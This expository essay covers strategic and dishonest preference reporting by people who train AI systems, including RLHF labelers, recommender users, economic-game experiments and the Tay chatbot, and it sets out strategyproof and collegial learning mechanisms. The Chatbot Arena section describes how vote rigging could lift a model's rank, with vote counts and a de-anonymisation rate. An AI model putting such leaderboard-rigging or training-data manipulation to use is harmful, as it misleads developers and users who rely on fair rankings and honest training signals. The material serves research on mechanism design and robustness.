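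Maximising the reward of the worst-off labeler fails for a different reason. Suppose that Ben now values humour and detail equally, with weights of (1/2, 1/2). Answer *a* gives each of them 1/2, and answer *b* gives Ann 3/4 and Ben 3/8. The system chooses *a*, because 1/2 is a better minimum than 3/8. If Ann again reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from *a*. The minimum for *a* falls to 0, so the system chooses *b*, and Ann gets 3/4 by pretending that she would be the worst-off under *a*. In this case the lie raises the true total from 1 to 9/8, but it lowers Ben's reward from 1/2 to 3/8, even though he is the worst-off labeler under *b*, whom the rule should protect.

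Ann lies about both direction and strength, claiming a dislike she does not have and making it as strong as her liking for humour. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers labelers who always choose the option they prefer, so they can misstate only the direction of a choice. It finds that in this limit RLHF converges to a strategyproof rule that amounts to a separate vote on each issue. The finding concerns a measure of the system's overall impact, which approaches a weighted sum of the labelers' separate contributions. Like the lottery over pairs of answers, such a sum can give people no reason to lie. A system that always picks the single highest-scoring answer lacks this protection. In the Borda example, two labelers made their favourite win by changing only the direction of one choice.

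### How much damage one labeler can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that a single strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". Their proof uses a feature that nobody cares about. A list of weights can be drawn as an arrow. Let *B* be the length of the longest such arrow that the system allows, and let *L* be the corresponding limit for an answer's features. Suppose both are 1 and there are eleven labelers.

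Ann's true weights are (0, 1, 0), so she cares only about the second feature. The other ten each have weights (0.1, 0, 0). Answer *a* has 0.9999 of the first feature and nothing else. Answer *b* has 0.01 of the second feature and 0.99995 of the third, which is worthless to everybody. The other ten get about 0.1 each from *a*, or 0.9999 in total, while *b* is worth 0.01 to Ann and nothing to anyone else.

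If Ann is honest, the system chooses *a* and she gets nothing. If she claims weights of (0, 0, 1), answer *b* appears to be worth 0.99995, which is just enough to beat *a*. Ann gains 0.01, and the group loses 99% of its welfare. She can put all her influence behind *b* because the honest labelers have no weight on the third feature.

Ann wins by only 0.00005, so this version of the lie would work reliably only if the system's estimates were extremely precise. Giving *a* 0.9 of the first feature would easily fix this, because she would then win by about 0.1 and still destroy nearly all the welfare. It matters much more that the other labelers' preferences are weak. Kleine Buening and colleagues set each of the other labelers' weights to *B*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the total number of labelers, so that together they have only as much influence as Ann can claim alone.

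If the ten others each had a weight of 1, answer *a* would score about 10 and Ann could not raise *b* above 1. Two such labelers would be enough to stop her. One of the original ten could also stop her by claiming a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, which would raise the score for *a* to about 1.9. The worst case therefore arises only if the others care little and stay honest while Ann lies.

The way the system chooses sets a more general limit on the harm one liar can do. It picks *b* over *a* only if the liar's reported preference for *b* is at least as large as everyone else's combined preference for *a*. With weights and features capped at *B* and *L*, no single report can favour one answer over another by more than 2*BL*. Because the liar actually gains from *b*, the group's total loss must be less than 2*BL*, and with *k* labelers its average loss must be less than 2*BL*/*k*. With a thousand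 labelers and both caps at 1, one liar can lower average welfare by less than 0.002, where the highest possible average is 1. A hundred liars who all wanted *b* could lower it by up to 0.2.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define social welfare as an average but compute the worst case as a sum. The share of welfare lost is the same either way. As an average, however, the loss in the example is about 0.09, and in larger groups it would shrink in proportion to their size. A single liar can destroy almost everything when there is little to destroy, but cannot do so when many people have strong preferences that point the same way. (The paper's separate bound on all strategyproof methods does not depend on this example, and neither does the median-based algorithm it proposes.)

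A liar may still face little opposition. A company may employ a thousand labelers, but perhaps only three will compare answers about a particular medicine or local dispute. If one of them lies, only the other two can counter the lie, and they may not care about the topic. Some systems also learn from small groups with a direct stake in the outcome. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, in which a few dozen people compared organisations that might receive donated food. The participants included representatives of the recipient organisations, who could gain by overstating the importance of what their own organisation offered. Noothigattu and colleagues report that the participants answered thoughtfully and that the fitted models predicted about 90% of their choices. This suggests that the participants were not careless, but it does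 not show that they were honest, because consistent lies would be just as easy to predict.

Damaging a whole reward model takes far more false answers than biasing it on one subject. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train reward models with between 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half. But reward models are usually tested on how often they pick the preferred answer of a pair, and that rate barely changed. When half of the labels were corrupt, choosing the answer with the highest reward worked no better than choosing at random, even though the model's scores kept rising.

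## Evidence that people act strategically towards learning systems

So far, the people who misled machines have been invented or simulated. Real people would have to notice that they could influence a machine, care enough to try, and work out what to do. Several experiments show that many people change their behaviour when they know an algorithm is learning from them. They mostly seem to do this to get better service for themselves or make the algorithm fairer, and there is little evidence that people misreport their preferences to gain at someone else's expense.

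### Listeners who train their own recommendations

The clearest evidence of strategic behaviour comes from a music player built to test for it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 657 people used the player in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random whatever the listeners did, so only the instructions differed between groups. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the aim was to learn what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest were told nothing new.

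People who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who had heard about listening time rated 6.4. Expecting personal recommendations added 3.6 ratings and led people to skip three more songs within the first five seconds. A wish to please the experimenters may explain some of these results, but it cannot easily explain them all. For example, people who heard about listening time gave three fewer ratings than people who heard nothing, although their instructions did not mention ratings. The promise of recommendations also added 4.7 ratings for people who used music services more than once a week, who presumably cared more about the recommendations, compared with 1.5 for everyone else.

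The experiment can't show whether the extra ratings were false, because it had no independent measure of what people thought of the songs. In the survey afterwards, though, one participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. The rating was false, but it gave the algorithm accurate information about the listener's taste, so this was teaching, like making one paperclip and one staple to show a robot that both matter. Another participant clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, so that YouTube would not pigeonhole them. This misled the algorithm, though only about their own feed.

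Cen and colleagues estimate from such answers that 47% of participants definitely behave strategically on the platforms they normally use and 28% do not, with the rest unclear. They had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so it is only a rough estimate.

These results come from what was effectively a game with one principal, because each listener expected to influence only their own recommendations. The group that was told about the general population was closer to the case of many principals. This group gave less feedback, which suggests that people made less effort when the benefit was not theirs. It is unknown whether their feedback was also less honest.

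### People who train an algorithm that affects others

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people would give up money to influence an AI's training. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, which offered them between $1 and $6. About half knew that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did.

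People training an AI might have rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later. The second experiment, with more than 330 people, therefore included a group whose responses would train an AI that only other people would face. This group also rejected more unfair offers than people who were not training anything, and did not differ significantly from those training an AI for themselves. However, rejecting an offer cost them very little. Only one round counted, and it paid 5% of the amount accepted, so turning down $3 meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, an average loss of about 0.6 cents.

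A learner that treated these rejections as everyday choices would overestimate how often people turn down unfair offers. Like the error caused by Ann's exaggerations, this error would not shrink with more data. But the people who trained the AI for others had no money to gain from it.

Later experiments make calculated self-interest look even less likely. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair proposals. When participants came back and learned that their responses would not be used for training, those who had trained an AI before still behaved as if they were training one, though a person lying for a purpose should have stopped. In a Washington University in St. Louis news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said that participants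 "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) is about as close as the research comes to testing whether people will mislead a learning system for profit. Some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. Accepting a low offer would earn them money twice, once immediately and again when the AI had learned to accept low offers too. Someone who normally rejected unfair offers could therefore have profited by pretending not to mind them. Across three experiments, participants generally rejected them anyway.

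### What happens when influence is shared

Unlike these experiments, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) measured how people respond when their data are mixed with other people's. Each of 127 "dictators" made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with another participant. One of these choices, drawn at random, was paid out. An algorithm then learned from the choices and made a 31st decision, which was worth half of the total pay. The researchers varied how much of the training data came from each dictator and whose pay the algorithm decided.

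| Who trained the algorithm | Whose pay it decided | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | The dictator's own pair | 66% |
| The dictator alone | Another pair | 69% |
| The dictator and one other | Both dictators' pairs | 80% |
| The dictator and 99 others | The dictator's own pair | 80% |

Sharing the training with even one other person made dictators more selfish. Klockmann and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. Losing financial influence cannot explain the change, because dictators who trained an algorithm only for another pair had no influence over their own 31st payment and were still about as generous as those who had it. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) draw the same conclusion in the version published in the *European Economic Review*.

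Strategic exaggeration does not explain the pattern well either. A selfish dictator who shared the training with one other person might have acted more selfishly to outweigh a generous partner. With 99 others, the same exaggeration would have had almost no effect on the algorithm, yet the choices were just as selfish. People also did not seem to offset what they expected from others, as Ann did when she cut back on gardening because Ben exaggerated. Dictators who shared the training with one person and expected the algorithm to be selfish made more selfish choices. This is only a correlation, and some dictators may have assumed that others were like them, since the researchers asked about expectations after the choices.

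People who trained the algorithm alone looked more generous than similar people who trained it as part of a crowd. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn people's real preferences, because it is hard to say which group showed them, and neither group had to lie to produce the difference.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, collects preferences from a very large crowd. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The result is a ranking rather than a system that acts on people's behalf, but model developers and their supporters have a clear interest in how a model ranks.

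Visitors to voting-based leaderboards are not supposed to know which model they are voting for. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a determined voter could identify a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time, and so vote for them regardless of their quality. The researchers used past votes to simulate how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model to first place.

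| Model's starting rank | Votes it already had | Dishonest votes needed to reach first place |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,071 | 696 |
| 3 | 77,509 | 1,668 |
| 4 | 19,307 | 1,880 |
| 5 | 47,703 | 3,127 |

These numbers are about 2% to 10% of the votes each model already had. A voter would have to enter many more questions than this, because the site picks models at random and the target model rarely comes up. Casting the 696 votes in the first row would take about 45,000 questions. The simulation also leaves out the site's defences. Chatbot Arena already limited how fast people could vote and screened for bots and malicious users, and it began adding further checks after the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024.

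*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes how votes on any pair of models can shift the rating of a third, so a dishonest voter does not have to wait for the favoured model to appear. Two labelers in the earlier Borda count example likewise helped y by lying about x and z. In the paper's simulations, based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred new votes were enough to raise a model's rank.

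Both studies measure how vulnerable the site is, which tells us little about how often people exploit it. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, but this is weak reassurance because a careful manipulator would try to look like an ordinary visitor. Someone has claimed online to have rigged votes there and won money by betting on the rankings. If true, this is a clear case of self-interested misreporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) did not look for dishonest votes, but it notes that the site tells developers when testing of their models begins and which aliases the models will have. This may make manipulation easier for developers, who have the strongest motive.

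Honest votes can also decide a close contest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which of two versions of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, someone had preferred a much lower-ranked model's answer to one from the version that had been second. Nothing suggests that these voters were dishonest, and the researchers could choose the two votes with hindsight. Swapping two models that are almost level also does little harm. But when so few votes can change a ranking, nobody can tell from the ranking alone whether lies or unusual opinions changed it.

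Carelessness is probably much more common than either. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward answers that look impressive, with bold headings and emojis, even when they are wrong. The company has a commercial interest in making volunteers look unreliable, and its disagreement with a vote does not prove that the voter was at fault. But if the criticism is right, these voters were sincere, and the strategic behaviour came from developers who tuned their models to please them. Surge AI says that Meta did this with a version of Llama 4 Maverick.

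### Labelers who train language models

No published experiment seems to have tested whether RLHF labelers misreport their preferences to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat it as a possibility and work out the consequences. Research on real labelers has mostly examined influences on their answers other than self-interest, as the following two papers do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) report a human study which found that labelers' preferences depend on what they believe the system in training can do, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes three studies of whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in the form that a learning algorithm assumes.

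A direct test would need labelers who want different things from the finished model and know roughly how it will combine their answers. Researchers could pay some of them according to what the model does after training and pay the others a flat fee, then compare the two groups' answers. The experiments with the dictator and ultimatum games already contain most of these elements, but they lack a group of people with opposing interests who can each gain by exaggerating to the same model.

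### Tay

The best-known real case is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks in 2016. In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues trace the failure to several problems. Tay learned from people who knew they could manipulate it. Its creators mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment. The users also disagreed about whether the entertainment should be offensive, and those who wanted it to be got their way by sending a great many extremely racist messages.

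Fickinger and colleagues compare the extreme messages to exaggeration like Ann's in the garden. The comparison holds only if the pranksters wanted a chatbot less racist than the messages they sent, which nobody appears to have measured.

If users wanted Tay to talk as they did, their messages were honest demonstrations. A strategyproof procedure would have recorded the same wishes, so it would not have helped. Microsoft's problem would have been how much weight it gave them. If users were instead enjoying embarrassing Microsoft, the episode was closer to sabotage. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will deliberately steer a public learning system and that they can do it quickly, since according to Treiman and colleagues the account had to close within 16 hours. It is much weaker evidence that people will misstate their preferences.

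Someone who sends a thousand sincere messages has not misreported anything, but has in effect voted a thousand times. Limiting how much Tay learned from each account would have reduced that person's influence without making anyone more honest. Fickinger and colleagues mention the volume of messages but focus on the exaggeration.

### Reasons to expect less manipulation

The theory may overstate the danger in everyday systems. An and Du point out that requiring guarantees for every possible case can rule out procedures that would perform well on realistic data, but they warn that learned procedures can fail badly when people adapt to them. Most people who contribute to a large system have very little influence over it, know almost nothing about what others report, and have limited time to spend on it.

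Having little influence weakens people's motive to lie but does not guarantee good data. The dictators who supplied 1% of the training data became more selfish, and the listeners whose ratings would serve the general population gave fewer ratings. A person may also have considerable influence even when each of their votes has little, as Tay and the leaderboard simulations illustrate.

Klockmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartling and colleagues (2015) in which people voted strategically to avoid casting the decisive vote for an unpopular result. These voters cared about blame as well as the outcome. In a large training set, almost nobody's contribution is decisive, so fear of blame will do less to restrain people who want the machine to favour them.

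Not knowing how a system learns hinders the precise lies described in the theory more than it hinders strategic behaviour in general. Cen's listeners adjusted their ratings after reading a short description of the algorithm, and participants in the first ultimatum experiments changed their behaviour without knowing how the AI would learn from them. Both groups may have been unable to make the changes that would benefit them most, and Cen and colleagues leave open whether acting strategically improves people's recommendations at all.

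Paid labelers usually have no financial stake in what a model says, so they lack the most obvious reason to lie. They may still care about its politics, its manners or how it treats people like them. The participants who trained an AI for strangers had no financial stake in it either, yet they gave up money to make it fairer. If labelers also act on their views of fairness, and those views differ, they could train a model towards different behavior even if none of them is selfish.

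Some people prefer to tell the truth. One of Cen's participants wrote that "it's easier to be honest about something than not", and the people who turned down low offers in the 2025 experiments passed up a chance to profit from a false impression. But this preference may be weaker when people are dealing with a machine. Treiman and colleagues cite a study by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) in which people were more likely to cheat when reporting the results of coin tosses to a machine than to a person, and another in which people felt less guilty about making unfair offers to an AI.

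## Honesty when a misleading demonstration is costly

If Ben cleans the kitchen to mislead the robot, he gives up an afternoon in the workshop, which he would have enjoyed more. In December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues proposed a remedy based on this kind of loss. They call a learning procedure *collegial* if people get enough of their reward from their own demonstrations that they have no incentive to mislead the machine.

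In their model, each person tries to maximise

β × (reward from own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot then does)

The weight β measures how much the demonstration matters to the person compared with the robot's action. It is unrelated to the rationality parameter also written β. At β = 0, a demonstration is only a message, like a ballot, and at β = 1 it matters as much as what the robot does. The weight α in the July paper measures the same thing on a scale from 0 to 1, with β = α/(1 − α). In the household of three, Ben gained by misleading the robot whenever α was below 2/3, that is, whenever β was below 2.

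### A bound for whole-number rewards

Suppose each person demonstrates one job, the robot then does one job, and every job is worth a whole number from 0 to M to each person. Fickinger and colleagues state that every mechanism is straightforward if β is greater than M.

The proof compares what a person loses by lying with what they can gain. Rewards are whole numbers, so a person who demonstrates anything other than a favourite job loses at least 1 unit of reward, which is multiplied by β. The robot's action is worth between 0 and M to them, so they can gain at most M by influencing it. If β exceeds M, lying therefore makes a person worse off, whatever other people do and however the robot learns.

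If Ben values the garden, kitchen and workshop at 0, 2 and 3, he gains 2 by cleaning the kitchen, because the robot then does the kitchen instead of the garden, but cleaning it also lowers his payoff by β. He stops lying once β reaches 2. The bound is 3 because it must hold for every possible learner, including one that would do the workshop only if Ben cleaned the kitchen.

The proof does not cover people with two favourites. If Ben valued the kitchen and the workshop at 3 each, he would do best to choose whichever of the two Cal chose, whatever the value of β. Strictly speaking, Ben would then have no dominant strategy and the learner would not be straightforward. But this does little harm, because he would still be showing the robot one of his real favourites.

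Longer tasks are a bigger problem. Fickinger and colleagues cap the reward for a single step at M, but in their model both the demonstration and the robot's trajectory last T steps. A demonstrator may lose as little as β by taking one false step and still change everything the robot does, which could be worth up to T × M.

Suppose each resident works for ten afternoons, and the robot then spends ten afternoons on the job they did most often in total. Ann always does the garden and Cal always cleans the kitchen. If Ben spends all ten afternoons in the workshop, the three jobs tie, and the robot does the garden because it settles ties alphabetically. If he spends one afternoon in the kitchen instead, the kitchen leads with 11, and the robot cleans it ten times. Ben gains 20 from this and loses β, so lying benefits him at any β below 20, although M is only 3. If Cal had chosen the workshop,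 Ben would have done best to stay there, so he has no dominant strategy. To cover every learner, the condition has to be β > T × M, which is 30 here.

Much of the trouble comes from letting a single afternoon decide the outcome. The robot could instead give each person one vote, for the job they did most often. To change his vote, Ben would then have to spend at least half his afternoons away from his favourite job. The loss from lying would grow with the length of the task as fast as the possible gain, and β > 2M would be enough.

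For rewards that need not be whole numbers, Fickinger and colleagues replace the minimum loss of 1 with γ, the smallest amount by which anyone's best action beats a worse one. The loss from lying is now at least βγ, so the condition becomes β > M/γ. With values of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, Ben's gap is 0.2 and the bound is 3. If he valued the kitchen at 0.49 and the workshop at 0.51, the bound would be 25.5. The bound has no upper limit because the gap can be arbitrarily small.

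This version also needs care when a task has several steps. Suppose one trajectory earns 0.51 twice and another earns 1 and then 0. The best single step earns 0.49 more than the next best, but the better trajectory earns only 0.02 more in total, so a person who falsely demonstrates the other one loses much less than γ indicates. The proof works if M is the most a whole trajectory can be worth and γ is the smallest gap between a person's best trajectory and a worse one.

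### How much a moderate cost prevents

Some people are so close to indifferent that only a very large β would keep them honest, but there may be few of them. Fickinger and colleagues calculate how many there are in an election with three voters and three options. Each voter's values add up to 1, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.

Take a voter whose values, from best to worst, are u₁, u₂ and u₃. If the other two voters agree, this voter cannot change the result. If one of them votes for this voter's favourite, an honest vote makes it win. Lying can help only when one of the others votes for this voter's second choice and the other for the third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 on average because the three values add up to 1. A vote for the second choice makes it win. Counting the reward from the demonstration, the two payoffs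 are:

- Honest vote: βu₁ + 1/3
- Vote for the second choice: βu₂ + u₂

At β = 0, a person gains by lying if u₂ is greater than 1/3. At β = 1, they gain only if 2u₂ is greater than u₁ + 1/3. Someone with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would lie at β = 0 but not at β = 1, because 2u₂ is 0.8 and u₁ + 1/3 is about 0.93. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would lie in both cases.

The possible sets of values form an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents one option being worth 1 and the others nothing. At β = 0, a voter may gain by lying if two of the options are each worth more than 1/3. For each pair of options, the values that meet this condition fill a smaller triangle with sides a third as long and a ninth of the area. The three pairs together cover 1/3 of all possible preferences.

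At β = 1, lying helps the voter for a smaller share of preferences. Each small triangle splits into two halves according to which of the two options the voter prefers. The line 2u₂ = u₁ + 1/3 runs from the corner where all three options are worth 1/3 to the side where the third option is worth nothing. Along that side of each half, u₁ goes from 1/2 to 2/3, and lying helps only while u₁ is below 5/9, a third of the way along. The line therefore cuts off a third of each half. Since the small triangles cover a third of all preferences, lying helps for 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of all preferences.

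The same calculation for any β gives a share of 1/(3(1 + 2β)). This is about 1.6% at β = 10 and 0.17% at β = 100, and it never reaches zero.

In July, Fickinger and colleagues had instead written that 1/9 is the share of preferences that people can exploit by announcing a vote but not by demonstrating one. By the calculation above, that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, so the December wording is correct.

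These figures count everyone who would lie in at least one situation, but that situation does not always arise. If the other two voters are honest and their favourites are random, one votes for a given voter's second choice and the other for the third 2/9 of the time. A voter with random preferences who knew how the others would vote could then gain from a lie about 7% of the time at β = 0 and 2.5% at β = 1.

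The December gridworld experiment seems less encouraging. One simulated person was always honest, and Fickinger and colleagues found that the other had a reason to be honest only when β was above about 100. That figure depends on the solver's units. The solver weighs β times the reward against a squared distance between feature counts, so two trajectories whose counts differ by 20 are 400 apart. A threshold of 100 therefore does not mean that a demonstration has to matter a hundred times as much as the robot's work, and it cannot be compared directly with the bounds on β.

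### Smaller costs with a better rule

The general bounds are high because they hold for every learner, including those that are easy to manipulate. A designer who can choose the learner may need a much smaller cost of lying. In *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, Birrell and Pass (2011) showed this for elections. They call a rule ε-strategyproof if no lie can raise anyone's expected reward by more than ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. If lying costs slightly more than ε, because it is unpleasant or takes effort to plan, people will be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues define ε-strategyproofness the same way for labelers.

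This tolerance does not help voting rules that involve no chance. Under any such rule with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, somebody's vote sometimes decides between an option they love and one they hate, so they can gain nearly 1 by misreporting. Birrell and Pass therefore add a little randomness. They start with an ordinary voting rule and count how many votes would have to change for each option to win. An option's chance of being chosen falls steadily as this number rises, and beyond a certain number it is zero. As a result, a single vote can shift the chances only slightly.

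In their example, 100 million people vote on three options and ε is 0.001. The rule always chooses an option that would have won if at most 12,500 votes had been different, so an option that is further ahead than that is certain to win. A person whose favourite is worth 0.2 more than the next option would be honest under this rule if β were above 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, whereas the general bound for Ben, who has the same gap, is 3.

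The method works only in large groups. With three options and ε = 0.1, the formula allows an error of 122 votes, which is acceptable in a town but too large for a household of three. Birrell and Pass also prove that if ε shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of voters n grows, the only rules left are Gibbard's lotteries over unilateral and duple schemes. The method is also weak against organised groups, because the bound on what a group can gain rises with the square of its size. In the example with 100 million voters, the bound no longer guarantees anything against a thousand people acting together.

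In mechanism design, economists usually consider only procedures in which people report honestly. They rely on the *revelation principle*: any result a procedure achieves with strategic people can also be achieved by one in which people report honestly. This principle can fail when lying is costly. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* sets out conditions under which it still holds. When those conditions aren't met, a designer who considers only honest procedures may miss a better one that tolerates some lying.

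### People at the controls

The July paper has a second model in which people demonstrate their preferences by operating the robot themselves. Fickinger and colleagues base it on the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a player tries different arms to find out which pays best. In their model, the people already know what each arm is worth to them. They take turns choosing an arm while the robot observes their choices but not their rewards, and once it has seen enough, the robot chooses for everyone. For the household, the arms are the garden, the kitchen and the workshop.

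Suppose that each person has T turns and the robot then acts once. Fickinger and colleagues measure honesty by the share of turns that a person spends on a favourite. They prove that an honest strategy always beats one with a share below *f* if

T > (value of the favourite) / ((1 − *f*) × (gap between the favourite and the next best))

Someone whose share is below *f* wastes more than (1 − *f*)T turns and loses at least the gap on each. If T is large enough, the total loss exceeds what the robot's single action could be worth. The proof assumes that other people do not react to what they see. If they did, a person might lie to influence them rather than the robot.

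For Ben, whose favourite is worth 0.6 and whose gap is 0.2, ruling out strategies that are less than 90% honest takes more than 30 turns, and ruling out those that are less than 99% honest takes more than 300. But the robot may not need such a high standard. If it gives each person one vote for the arm they chose most often, an occasional false turn doesn't change the vote, so the robot only needs to rule out strategies that are less than half honest. For Ben, that takes more than 6 turns. Fickinger and colleagues show that this version of plurality voting makes honesty dominant, has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes, as long as nobody's gap is too small for the number of turns.

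Knowing everyone's favourite is still not enough to serve them well. A robot that serves one person can watch for a while, copy that person's favourite and lose nothing. But Fickinger and colleagues prove that when a robot serves several people, its losses can keep growing in proportion to the time it works, even if everyone always picks their true favourite. For example, Ann and Ben's compromise is the kitchen, but neither of them ever chooses it. A robot that does the garden or the workshop instead loses 0.1 per person every afternoon, however long it watches. The robot would learn more if people made mistakes, because someone who sometimes picks their second choice shows that it is nearly as good as their first.

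### Learning whole rankings

To find compromises, the robot has to learn more than which options people like best. Fickinger and colleagues propose an algorithm that gets people to work through all their options in order. Below, M is the number of options.

1. In each of M rounds, every person chooses an option. The robot carries it out only if that person has not chosen it before.
2. An option receives 1 point from each person who chooses it in the first round, 1/2 point in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on.
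3. After each round, there is a small chance that the process stops and the robot picks an option completely at random.
4. If the process reaches the end, the robot draws an option with probability proportional to its points.

With M options, the chance of stopping after each round is 1 − 1/2^(1/M), or about 21% for three options, which gives an even chance of ending early over all the rounds. People have a reason to choose their best options first because they may not get another turn and because they prefer to get rewards sooner. An early choice also earns an option more points in the final draw.

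The algorithm has a loophole, however, because nothing forces people to choose something new. Suppose that Ann does the garden and then the kitchen, while Ben honestly does the workshop, the kitchen and the garden. In the third round, Ann has only the workshop left. If she does it, the garden and the workshop end up with 4/3 points each and the kitchen with 1, so the final draw is worth 0.327 to her. If she asks for the garden again, the robot refuses, the workshop gets only 1 point, and the draw is worth 0.36 to her. She loses nothing by skipping the workshop, because doing it is worth nothing to her. She would not skip the kitchen, because doing it is worth 0.4 to her. The robot can close the loophole by filling in the missing options itself or by making each person's points add up to the same total.

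Even with honest rankings, the algorithm is only slightly better for Ann and Ben than a coin flip between their favourites. The random pick is worth 0.333 to each of them and the final draw 0.327, so the robot's action is worth 0.33 on average, compared with 0.3 from the coin flip. The kitchen would have given them 0.4, but the final draw picks it less often than either of the other jobs.

The theoretical guarantee concerns *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare the robot achieves. Fickinger and colleagues give a distortion of order √(M log M). The result comes from *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as the *harmonic scoring function*.

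The proof relies on each person's values adding up to 1. An option that a person ranks third is then worth at most 1/3 to them, because the two options above it are worth at least as much. In general, an option ranked *k*th is worth at most 1/*k*, so an option's total points are never less than its total welfare. If the best option has many points, the final draw picks it fairly often. If it has few points, its welfare must also be low, and a random pick does not do much worse. In both cases, the distortion is at most 2√(M(ln M + 1)).

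With 100 options, the robot therefore achieves at least 1/47 of the best possible welfare, compared with 1/100 for picking at random. With fewer than 15 options, the formula gives a weaker guarantee than picking at random. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical results should be much better. Without the assumption that values add up to 1, a person could care enormously about one option, and Boutilier and colleagues show that even a randomized rule could then have a distortion of order M.

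This method also works without a cost of lying. *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* (Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh, 2018) uses the same points in a rule that works with ordinary ballots. The rule either picks an option at random or draws one person's ballot and then picks an option from it, with chances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the ranking. Each ballot has a fixed total influence, and the best way to use it is to rank the options honestly, so the rule is strategyproof even when β = 0.

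Bhaskar and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can have a distortion below order √(M log M). Without requiring honesty, the best possible distortion is of order √M. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to achieve it. So requiring honesty worsens the guarantee only by a factor of order √(log M), which is small compared with the loss from using rankings.

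To do much better, the robot would have to learn how strongly people feel. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a rule under which each person receives a random threshold between 0 and 1 and reports which options are worth more to them than that. In a large enough group, the answers show almost exactly which option is best overall. But this rule is not strategyproof, since Ann can claim that only the garden passes, whatever her threshold. A collegial procedure could in principle make Ann worse off for claiming this, but only if she had to act on it.

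### When the machine does most of the work

Collegial mechanisms require people's own actions to matter much more than the machine's, so a machine that meets this condition does little for the people it serves. At β = 3, the bound for Ben, the demonstration has three quarters of the total weight and everything the robot does afterwards has one quarter. At β = 25.5, the bound for someone who is nearly indifferent, the demonstration has 96% of the weight.

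The longer the robot works, the harder these conditions are to meet. In the bandit model, keeping Ben at least 90% honest took more than 30 turns when the robot acted only once afterwards. If the robot then worked for a thousand afternoons, its work could be worth a thousand times as much. By the same argument, each person would then need more than 30,000 turns, so many that people would do better to keep the controls.

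The loss from giving a false demonstration deters people least when the machine is most capable, which is also when misleading it would do the most damage. In the office supplies example, a person makes two items and the robot then makes 90 or 100. Ann values paperclips at 0.3 and staples at 0.7, so she loses at most 0.8 by demonstrating falsely, if she makes two paperclips instead of two staples. She gains 13 if the robot makes staples instead of the mixed batch. A machine that could run a factory would widen the gap further, because nothing Ann could make by hand would matter nearly as much to her as what the machine made.

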